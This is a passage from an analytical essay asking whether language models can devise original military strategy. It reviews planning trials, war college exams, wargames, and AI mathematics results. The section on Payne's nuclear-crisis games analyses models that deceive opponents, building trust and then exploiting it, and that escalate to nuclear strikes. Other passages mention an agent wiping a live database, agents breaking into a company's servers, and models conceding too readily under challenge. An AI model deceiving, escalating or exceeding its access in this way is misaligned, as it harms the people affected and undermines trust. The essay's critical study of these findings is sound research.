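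The opponent was weak, however. The game's built-in program moved enemy ground units to fixed positions at three crossings, sent enemy aircraft round a fixed patrol route, and did not react to the plan as a whole. Each friendly unit likewise kept its original order until the battle ended or the system issued a new plan. The test could show whether a plan suited a known, mostly stationary defence, but not whether it would work against an enemy who adapts.

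The scoring also favoured steady advances. A side gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units destroyed or pulled back across a bridge. A feigned retreat that drew the defenders out of position would lose points at first, and would gain points overall only if it led to enough enemy losses or new crossings. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), an Italian army officer's critique that uses *COA-GPT* as its case study, compares reliance on such numbers to the American use of body counts in Vietnam. It cites a survey in which only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success. Goecks and Waytowich used their score to compare plans and did not train the model on it, so the scoring is less of a danger than it would be in a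 system that learned to maximise it.

This experiment gives little evidence of novel strategy. The doctrine in the prompt gave the model a list of known manoeuvres to choose from. For the human feedback, the researchers wrote two instructions in advance and used them every time. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to hold one bridge with only the scout unit, split most of the rest into two groups and send both towards the enemy artillery. People therefore supplied the main idea of a plan in the second instruction, and the model turned it into orders.

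Both versions of GPT-4 date from 2023, and current models would surely write better plans. It is hard to tell from the published literature whether those plans would also be more original. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that military secrecy and companies' commercial interests still limit public evaluations of complete systems for generating courses of action.

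### Hermes in the classroom

In or shortly before April 2023, the Marine Corps tried out a language model with students learning to plan campaigns at its School of Advanced Warfighting. Volunteers from Scale AI adapted an exercise in which student teams designed peacetime military activities and investments to deter an adversary. The volunteers built a model called Hermes and loaded it with doctrine, including the adversary's, as well as open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. They also taught the students how to question the model and watch for false answers.

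The students mostly used Hermes to learn about the situation. Jensen and Tadross report that the students asked about trade links, election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects, and about doctrine, such as how a country uses its diesel submarines. Hermes answered the doctrinal questions very well, which helped the students work out what the adversary might do. Language models in general struggled with distances and counting, a serious weakness when a plan depends on both. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that the Army War College later found poor geospatial reasoning in another system, Donovan.

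Students also used Hermes to generate hypotheses about where and when their side might gain an advantage. This was the part of the trial closest to original strategy, but Jensen and Tadross give no example of a hypothesis that surprised the instructors. The team recorded the students' questions and discussed the trial with them informally, but did not compare their plans with those of students who worked without the model. Tadross also worked for the company that built Hermes. Jensen and Tadross call the trial a pilot that only illustrates what is possible.

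### Real planning at U.S. Forces Japan

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner, gives a more informative account of how a headquarters used models in its actual work. He and other planners at U.S. Forces Japan used them while designing a campaign plan for the command's transformation. They worked mainly on classified networks, where they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, a military data and decision-support program. They also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offers models from several companies.

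The models in his article produced frameworks for the command's own roles, missions and functions, although summaries can give the impression that they wrote several war plans. U.S. Forces Japan has to manage military readiness, the alliance with Japan, policy and diplomacy at the same time, under different authorities and with different measures of success. Each framework was coherent and sorted the tasks neatly, but each failed in a different place, usually because it ranked one role above another that could not be made secondary.

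Although doctrine discourages it, the planners then recommended that the commander stop looking for a single framework and accept three roles, each with its own missions and functions. The command's purpose would be to integrate the roles without ranking them. Denzel credits the models with helping the team reach this recommendation, because new frameworks took so little effort to produce that the planners could generate many, see where each one failed and ask why.

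This is probably the best public example of a language model contributing to a new idea in a military headquarters. The models contributed indirectly, by supplying a series of failures from which people drew a conclusion about how to organise a headquarters in peacetime. The conclusion was new to the command, but Denzel does not show that it was new to the profession, and its practical effect is unknown. There was no comparison group, and a team with whiteboards and more time might have reached the same conclusion.

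Denzel also argues that the limit is permanent. He says someone with authority must choose what matters most when objectives conflict, so better data, prompts or models cannot supply the answer. He is right that responsibility for a war's priorities cannot come from a calculation. But the forecast is about ideas, and Manstein's case shows that the person who has the idea need not be the one who decides.

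Denzel's other observation counts more heavily against the forecast. He found that models tended to weight objectives evenly and produce complete lists of tasks, whereas successful campaigns usually neglect some things to concentrate on one. If models reliably avoid that kind of imbalance, they will tend to miss plans like Manstein's, which weakened one attack to strengthen another. However, this is one planner's experience with the models of one period. Researchers could test it by asking newer models to argue for deliberately unbalanced plans.

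### The strikes on Iran

On 28 February 2026, two days after Denzel's article appeared, the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose the weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop notes that he did not name any system.

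The reports that a language model took part in the attack rest mainly on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude (Angelo 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). Reuters had one source and said it was not clear how the military had used the model (The Statesman, *War by algorithm*). The Washington Post spoke to three people familiar with Maven and gave the most detail. It reported that Maven with Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*).

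These reports are credible on the main point, because several news organisations published them and Denzel had already described, under his own name, the same pairing of Maven and Claude at another headquarters. It is much less certain how the work was divided between the two. Maven merges satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence, and nobody has said publicly which of its outputs came from Claude. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* describes Claude's precise function as classified.

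Secondary reports have also inflated the numbers. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A summary by OODA Loop credits Maven and Claude with finding and prioritising all 1,000, but the Post wrote "hundreds". Armed forces also prepare target lists before a war, so the pace of the strikes does not mean that a machine found the targets that day.

The Post's sources said that the system turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If so, speed alone had a military consequence. Nobody can rerun the campaign without the software to check this. Speed also does not show that the targets were correct, or that destroying them served the aims of the war.

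Finding and ranking targets is staff work within a campaign that people have already designed. A novel strategic idea would be a new answer to what to attack to make Iran change course, and no public report attributes one to a model. Cooper said his forces were "achieving lethal effects in entirely new ways", but he credited a combination of lethality, decision and rapid innovation and named no idea that came from software. Given military secrecy, the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that models have produced no such ideas.

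### Agent Network

The Pentagon intends to give AI agents a larger part in this work. Its January 2026 strategy included a project called Agent Network, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises as agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution". That wording would cover the operational level of war.

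The Pentagon launched a narrower project on 25 June. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The contractors include Palantir, which makes Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company. The department's chief AI officer called the project "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the announcement contains no test results, so the speed is so far only a claim by the department and its contractors. The department promises testing during development and fielding.

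Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, doubts that agents can do such work reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) outlines his argument that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token it produces, so it will give a wrong answer to a task that needs more operations than its tokens allow. For example, a planner might want the best order in which to strike 20 targets. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many for a model to examine one by one in writing.

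The argument holds for a model that works alone and has to be exactly right. It is weaker for an agent, which can pass the calculation to a purpose-built program. Human planners cannot examine every order either, so they use rules of thumb and settle for a good plan. Sikka's point is a reason to check an agent's answers, but not a reason to think that agents will never have a good idea.

Checking may be the harder problem. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen such systems compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He also said that one company's agent had wiped a live database, and warned that agents cannot tell when they are going wrong unless people set them up carefully. A Defense Department official outside the project said that many offices were building their own agents, that tracking how each one performs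 was a major challenge, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. An enemy could make this worse by feeding the agents decoys and false signals. War on the Rocks warns that as models improve, their more persuasive reasoning may hide a weak assumption from an officer who has only seconds to judge it.

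## War college tests and simulated wargames

Examiners can question a model at length, which an officer with only seconds to judge its advice cannot do. Wargames let researchers see how a model's choices fare against an opponent's. Both kinds of test deal with whole campaigns and crises, so they come closer to strategy than the Air Force's planning trials do. They also leave a record of the models' explanations.

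### An oral examination for four models

The U.S. Army War College educates senior officers, who take an oral examination after their core courses. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes MilBench, a pilot in which faculty members gave this examination to commercial models.

Examiners normally choose three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen in advance. The student spends about five minutes answering each one and then ten minutes on unscripted follow-up questions. The panel grades how well the student combines ideas from different courses, thinks strategically and communicates. A student needs at least a B in every category.

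In February and March 2026, three panels gave oral exams to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. The models had no syllabus or course readings. Each session lasted 15 minutes to an hour and covered two or three questions. For one question, the models had to propose a strategy to keep hostile powers from establishing a presence in the Western Hemisphere.

| Model | Mean grade (maximum 4.33) | Letter grade | Number of category grades |
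|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ | 13 |

Boyce and colleagues count all four models as having passed, based on combined grades. ChatGPT's lowest category grade was a B-minus, which would fail a student.

Claude's lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published statistics make it appear. The analysis treats each category grade as independent evidence, but an examiner normally gave three grades for the same performance, so Claude's 16 grades come from only five or six scoresheets. With five scoresheets per model, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Claude and ChatGPT about 1% of the time, compared with the published figure of less than 0.1%.

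The graders are a bigger source of doubt. Eight faculty members volunteered, and all knew they were examining AI. Six rated the models average or better compared with graduating students. Their comments ranged from "among the best students I've seen in five years" to "barely passing". One examiner gave grades in the A range but, in a later survey, predicted below-average or failing grades. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts.

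MilBench is good evidence that models know strategy as the War College teaches it. To earn the top grade for strategic thinking, a student must show exceptional creative, historical, ethical or systems thinking and take account of other viewpoints, but doesn't have to tell the examiners anything they don't already know. Boyce and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying the examination tests a grasp of strategic frameworks, not independent decisions with serious consequences.

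Some answers also suggest that the models drew on common material. When examiners let them choose a regional command to discuss, all four picked the Indo-Pacific, which Boyce and colleagues attribute to the amount of public writing about it. Claude gave two panels nearly the same opening answer to the same question. Both results are consistent with the concern that armies using the same model would get similar plans.

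### Answering and asking

Boyce and colleagues conclude that "the answers are no longer the hard part", and that officers should concentrate on knowing what to ask. The models' responses to follow-up questions support this view. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement system as current and invented a reference to the War College's curriculum. Gemini started well but then repeated itself, and it graded itself A, A and A-minus where the faculty gave it B, B and B-plus. The examiners caught these faults because they knew the subject and could ask further questions about weak answers.

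But in the pilot, only people asked questions and models only answered them, so it cannot show that people will stay better at asking. In a simple experiment, a model could examine a student or another model, and faculty could compare its questions with a colleague's without knowing who wrote which. The result would matter for the forecast because an original idea often starts with a question, as Manstein's did when he asked why the army's plan aimed at only a partial victory.

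The models also conceded easily. When an examiner told Grok that its answers were too operational, it agreed at once and changed the level of its answers. When another challenged Claude on a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." An adviser who drops an idea at the first objection could not have persisted as Manstein did. But a model should concede a real error, so examiners would also have to challenge correct answers to find out whether it can tell the difference.

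### Donovan in Army wargames

The War College had worse results with an older system a year earlier. In late May 2025, it used Scale AI's Donovan as the assistant in a week-long secret-level wargame. Wilcox and Pfaff write that Donovan was unreliable at calculations. When asked for a movement time, it produced a plausible number from its data instead of working one out. Its weak geospatial reasoning made movement tables even worse, and it lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory.

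On 18 July 2025 the War College used Donovan again, in a course for staff officers that centred on the Army's Pacific command. Wilcox and Metcalf report that this time it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Instructors discouraged the team from using Donovan at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for a solution and got a plan that looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

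The failure most relevant to original strategy came on 1 July 2025, in a crisis exercise for students on the basic course for Army strategists. The students had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber attack. They never mentioned Taiwan, the most likely cause of a war between the two countries, and neither did Donovan's output. The scenario and the students' papers had not mentioned it either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that such models cannot reason abductively.

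The episode is poor evidence for that conclusion. The students also failed to mention Taiwan, and nobody infers from this that people cannot reason abductively. Taiwan was not a new idea, since the facilitator noticed its absence because earlier classes used to bring it up. GPT-4o's training text certainly contained a great deal about Taiwan, so the model did not lack the material to raise it. It may also have learned to avoid sensitive subjects. In the MilBench examinations, ChatGPT avoided naming current adversaries until the examiners told it to, and Gemini described Chinese activities at length without using the word "China". Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal.

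Teaching exercises have also gone better than this. A Small Wars Journal article (2026) on a November 2025 wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College reports that AI let novice planners do more work and apply doctrine in more depth. That is a real benefit, but applying doctrine well is almost the opposite of finding an idea that doctrine lacks.

### Which failures would later systems remove?

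Donovan ran on GPT-4o, which predates the first reasoning models. It did not improve between the games because, according to Wilcox and Pfaff, the program that bought the licences could not pay Scale AI to fix the faults. The wargame results therefore reflect one product built on an old model.

| Failure | Date | What would probably fix it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at calculations | Late May 2025 | A program that does the arithmetic | Wrong inputs |
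| Weak geospatial reasoning | Late May 2025 | Mapping and route-planning software | Judging what the terrain means for a plan |
| Forgetting earlier exchanges | Late May 2025 | A longer working memory and stored notes | Knowing which note matters now |
| Missing Taiwan | 1 July 2025 | A newer model, or a direct request for omissions | Unknown |
| Ignoring resource limits | 18 July 2025 | A check of every plan against stocks | The team's deference to the machine |

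Tools would remove most of the first three failures. Wilcox and Pfaff hint at this when they say an assistant that writes movement tables must be able to do the calculations. Two months after the July games, the best tool in the Air Force's DASH trials kept almost all its plans within such limits, although its makers had prepared the data carefully.

Better models could make the deference worse, because a team will check a system less often if it is usually right.

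Nobody has published a repeat of the Taiwan exercise with a current model, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could leave an important fact out of several scenarios, give the scenarios to old models, new models and officers, and count how often each group supplied the missing fact without a hint. Doing well would show that a model can fill a gap with existing knowledge, which is useful but falls short of original strategy.

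### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Games in which models play both sides give a fuller view of their strategic behaviour, but the early ones were crude. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a two-move crisis game between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. Differences on the rest depended partly on the choice of model and its setup. How aggressive the models were also depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players. The simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds did not produce the differences seen among people.

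Agreement with experts is a good standard for a model meant to imitate them, but not for judging originality, because a player with a better idea than the experts would also disagree with them.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategy scholar at King's College London, built a longer game. In each match, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Claude Sonnet 4 dated from May 2025, and Anthropic had released stronger models before the study came out.

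Each turn has three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the opponent's next action and says how confident it is.
3. **Decision.** It announces an intention, called the signal, and privately chooses an action, which may be different.

Both sides choose at the same time from a list of 30 actions. Payne scores each action from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war), with all-out conventional war at 100. The models do not see these scores. The side whose action scores higher gains territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gains enough territory wins. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knows about the change.

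Payne found a distinct style in each model. Claude escalated steadily but never chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini was erratic and described its unpredictability as a tool. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and aggressive in games with one. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline and only two of six with one.

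An earlier study by Payne and a colleague gives the styles some support, since it found similar differences among the same companies' models in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. The evidence that deadlines matter is weaker. If they made no difference, chance would still split GPT-5.2's results this completely, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

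### Deception

Claude's actions matched its signals on 72% of turns, GPT-5.2's on 75% and Gemini's on 50%. Payne is most impressed by how Claude's signaling changed with the level of its actions. Claude had truthfully announced 84% of its low-level actions, but it had announced something milder before 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones. He concludes that it built up trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once they were high.

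Payne's measure of deception accounts for part of this pattern. An action counts as matching if it falls within 50 points of the signal. Actions near the bottom of the scale are so close together that a model could announce limited sanctions (20 points), order artillery and air strikes (60 points) and still count as honest. Most of the nuclear actions are at least 100 points apart, so almost any departure from a nuclear signal counts as deception. Payne also groups the turns by the action taken, and the most extreme actions would tend to exceed their signals even if a model chose both at random.

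A smaller effect remains after these objections. Over the whole tournament, Claude did more than it had announced on 18% of turns and less on 11%, whereas GPT-5.2 did more on 10% and less on 15%. The models' private explanations also refer to what the opponent will believe and how to exploit it. If those explanations reflect what produced the choices, this is deliberate deception in any ordinary sense. Payne acknowledges this uncertainty and reduces it by making each model write its assessment before it decides.

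Payne's most dramatic example is weaker evidence than it first appears. In a game with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on Gemini's forces on turn 19. Payne says that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for bluffing. But GPT-5.2 had signalled the action it chose, at 725 points, and an accident in the simulation then raised the action to 1,000. The explanation he quotes is about stopping the enemy before turn 20 and does not mention reputation.

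It is also unclear whether a false signal could deceive an opponent about the move it came with. Payne describes signals in one appendix as the only communication within a turn, but in another as something the opponent sees on the next turn. If opponents saw signals only after the move, a model could use them to shape later expectations but not to set up an immediate surprise.

### Reading the opponent

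Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but how serious an 85-point error is depends on where it falls on his scale. Near the bottom, it is nearly the whole distance from a formal diplomatic protest (3) to strikes deep inside the opponent's territory (90), while near the top it is less than the gap between two neighbouring actions. Opponents also often repeat their last action, so the forecasts would show insight only if they were more accurate than guessing that the opponent will do the same again.

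The models sometimes misjudged their opponents at critical moments. In a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead after ten turns and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted something less than a strike. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had signaled to poor self-control and never treated it as a possible strategy.

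A Chinese test that includes human players, *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gives results less favourable to the models. It took its questions from more than 400,000 recorded games on MiaoSuan, an online wargaming platform. About 150 people and several models answered questions on three skills: understanding a battlefield, reading an opponent's attitude to risk and reward, and deciding what to do. People scored far higher than the models on the first two.

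| Skill | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the battlefield, overall | 79.9 | Doubao-v1, 58.2 |
| Analysing a complex situation | 85.9 | GLM-4V, 37.5 |
| Reading the opponent, overall | 77.9 to 85.7 | DeepSeek R1, 49.1 |
| Predicting a risk-taking opponent | 80.0 to 86.3 | Qwen3, 35.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to strategy. The researchers told the models that the opponent liked risk and asked what the opponent would do next, and the models mostly picked the wrong answer. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because training text contains mostly cautious behaviour. In Payne's games, all three models also sometimes failed to anticipate a sudden escalation.

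The models in the Chinese test date from mid-2025 or earlier, so its scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Its questions about opponents also do not measure what makes the best strategists better. A group of national-level competitors and military strategy instructors scored 85.5 on reading the opponent, while the experienced players ranked below them scored 85.7. Because the test is multiple-choice, a model also cannot get credit for an answer that the designers did not think of.

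### Was any of it new to strategists?

Payne says that the models reason in ways that students of international relations would recognise. He likens them to thinkers including Thomas Schelling, who analysed how threats become credible, and Herman Kahn, who described escalation as a ladder. He does not say that the models invented a strategy.

Claude's supposed method of building trust when the stakes are low and exploiting it when they are high is old. British intelligence used it in the Second World War, when double agents fed Germany accurate information for years so that Germany would believe their lies about the Normandy landings. The economist Joel Sobel modelled it mathematically in 1985. As Payne points out, Gemini's cultivated irrationality is Richard Nixon's "madman theory".

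Some of the models' ideas came from their instructions. Payne's briefing describes the leader of one state as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic but "ultimately calculating", with ideological fervour and pragmatic wisdom. Playing that leader, Gemini wrote that it could separate its public ideological fervour from its private pragmatic calculations. A copy of Claude in the same role wrote about exploiting its reputation for unpredictability. Payne counts the models' talk of a closing window of opportunity as support for a theory about rising powers, but Claude was quoting the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again.

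Payne answers the charge that the briefing determined how the models behaved by pointing out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that the models came up with the ideas themselves.

Payne himself drew the conclusions he presents as challenges to theory, from watching the games. One is that two sides that find each other credible may escalate faster. The evidence is a single game in which two copies of Claude reached a knockout on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2, with equally high credibility, played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Payne also connects the idea to work Richard Ned Lebow published in 1981.

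The design of Payne's game left little room for original strategy. A player could not propose a new alliance, make a secret offer or attack from an unexpected direction unless that was on the list of 30 actions. A fixed list of moves can still allow discovery, as when AlphaGo found move 37 on a board with 361 points. But in Go the value of each stone depends on the rest of the position, whereas the result of a turn in Payne's game depends mostly on which player escalated further.

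### Where the escalation comes from

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's 21 games, and 76% reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less severe choices to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to drawing lessons about war from such results. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgement under pressure, and that its value lies in the players' experience, their quarrels and the discussion afterwards, when they explain their thinking. They call it a category error to treat a game between models as a substitute, because it produces data about models. They attribute the models' escalation to training text, which includes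 classic works on nuclear strategy that discuss threats and resolve at length, but contains much less about how to end a crisis.

The objection is right about human conflict, but it weakens the forecast less, because the forecast is about models. A brilliant strategy devised by a model in Payne's games would have counted. But the games lack a human opponent, so a strategy that beats GPT-5.2 may work only because of GPT-5.2's habits. The amateur's loop of stones worked against a Go program in the same way, and would have failed against a strong human player.

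Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, extends the criticism to matrix games, in which players argue for what they want to do and an umpire rules on it. She doubts that models will ever play these games as people do, because models hold no grudges, do not forget things the way people do, and may break the rules to reach a goal. These differences are a reason not to use a model to imitate a foreign leader. Most of them matter less when a model is looking for good plans, since AlphaGo was useful where it played unlike a person. Rule-breaking still matters, because a trick that exploits the game would not work in a war.

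League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried to reproduce the nuclear escalation and at first could not. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

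They suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, since it had no assigned goals and no fixed list of moves.

Payne's own rules fit their explanation. A side that concedes loses territory, and territory decides the winner. A threat against cities scores low until either side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, and much higher afterward. The models were not shown the scores, but they were shown when territory changed hands. Gemini launched its all-out attack in a scenario whose briefing called for it, saying that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

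The models still differed under the same rules. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. So both explanations are partly right. The influence of objectives matters more to anyone hoping to get original strategy from a model. The same model may look timid, reckless or inventive depending on how its instructions define winning, so a single game is a poor guide to what it can do.

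### Models as judges

A large-scale search for original strategy would need thousands of games, far more than human umpires could judge, but models could judge them instead. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), an October preprint not yet peer-reviewed, measures how consistently models judge games.

Epstein used 378 actions from nine runs of an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The players followed a script. For each action, a player claimed odds of success, the judge converted those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept every die roll the same, so an outcome could change only if the ruling changed. The judges were Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

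Running the same judge again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's target, and 14% to 16% when it set the target on its own. Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than a repeat run did. The amount of freedom the judge had therefore mattered more than which model did the judging.

Small chances of a ruling changing add up over a campaign. Suppose a plan depends on ten rulings, each with a 5% chance of changing on a second run. The chance that all ten stay the same is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each ruling has a 15% chance of changing, that falls to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. A researcher who saw a surprising plan succeed once would need to repeat the judging many times before trusting the result.

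Total scores can stay almost the same even when many individual rulings change. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes moved by eight. One of the exercise's published findings rested on only 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. An original plan would be one case among thousands, so an accurate average would not help identify it.

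Repetition reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that every judge shares, and Epstein says he measured stability, not correctness. He cites a warning from the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin that methods which assume people already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". Strict rules make judges more consistent by holding them to the beliefs of whoever wrote the rules. Judges following a rulebook written in 1939 by officers who thought the Ardennes unsuitable for tanks would have given Manstein's plan poor odds every time.

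## Original results in other fields, and whether they carry over to war

A wargame's rules reflect its designers' beliefs about war. A proof checker applies only the rules of logic, so it accepts a correct proof even if every expert thought the idea behind it was hopeless. The usual checker is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer test each step of a proof. In 2026 models used Lean to settle questions that people had failed to answer for decades, and these results are the best evidence that models can have original ideas.

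### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked problems that looked especially hard and interesting, and a solution by a person had to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and three days, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Writing in Lean adds a lot of work. An OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

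Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more problems. The successful attempts cost at most about $5,100 in total, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so over 97% of the money went on failures. Astra failed more than 170 times, which was manageable because a computer did the checking. An army that searched for plans in the same way would need officers to read the failures too.

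There is unusually good evidence that these solutions are new. Nobody was known to have solved any of the 68 problems by August 2026, and the models had no internet access. Such care is necessary because an earlier claim of this kind was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

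By 29 October 2026, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. By its count, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and chose to publish manuscripts on about 9% of them.

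Checking was far from complete in early December. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also reworked 14 more, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects that most of the results are correct or fixable, but that some proofs contain errors that may be serious. He worries most about those without a Lean proof. One of the best-known results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had not passed verification by late November. A number theorist whose work it simplified told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone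 understood it, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays.

A few of the manuscripts are so badly written that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Models may be no better than experts at screening such work. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination when asked about the release. A proof checker can settle that kind of disagreement between two models, but a military staff that used one model to screen another's campaign plans would have no equivalent check.

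The release also bears on the War College's advice that officers concentrate on asking good questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model had come up with these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people cannot count on remaining the only ones who can come up with good questions.

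### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read.

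The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in it. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

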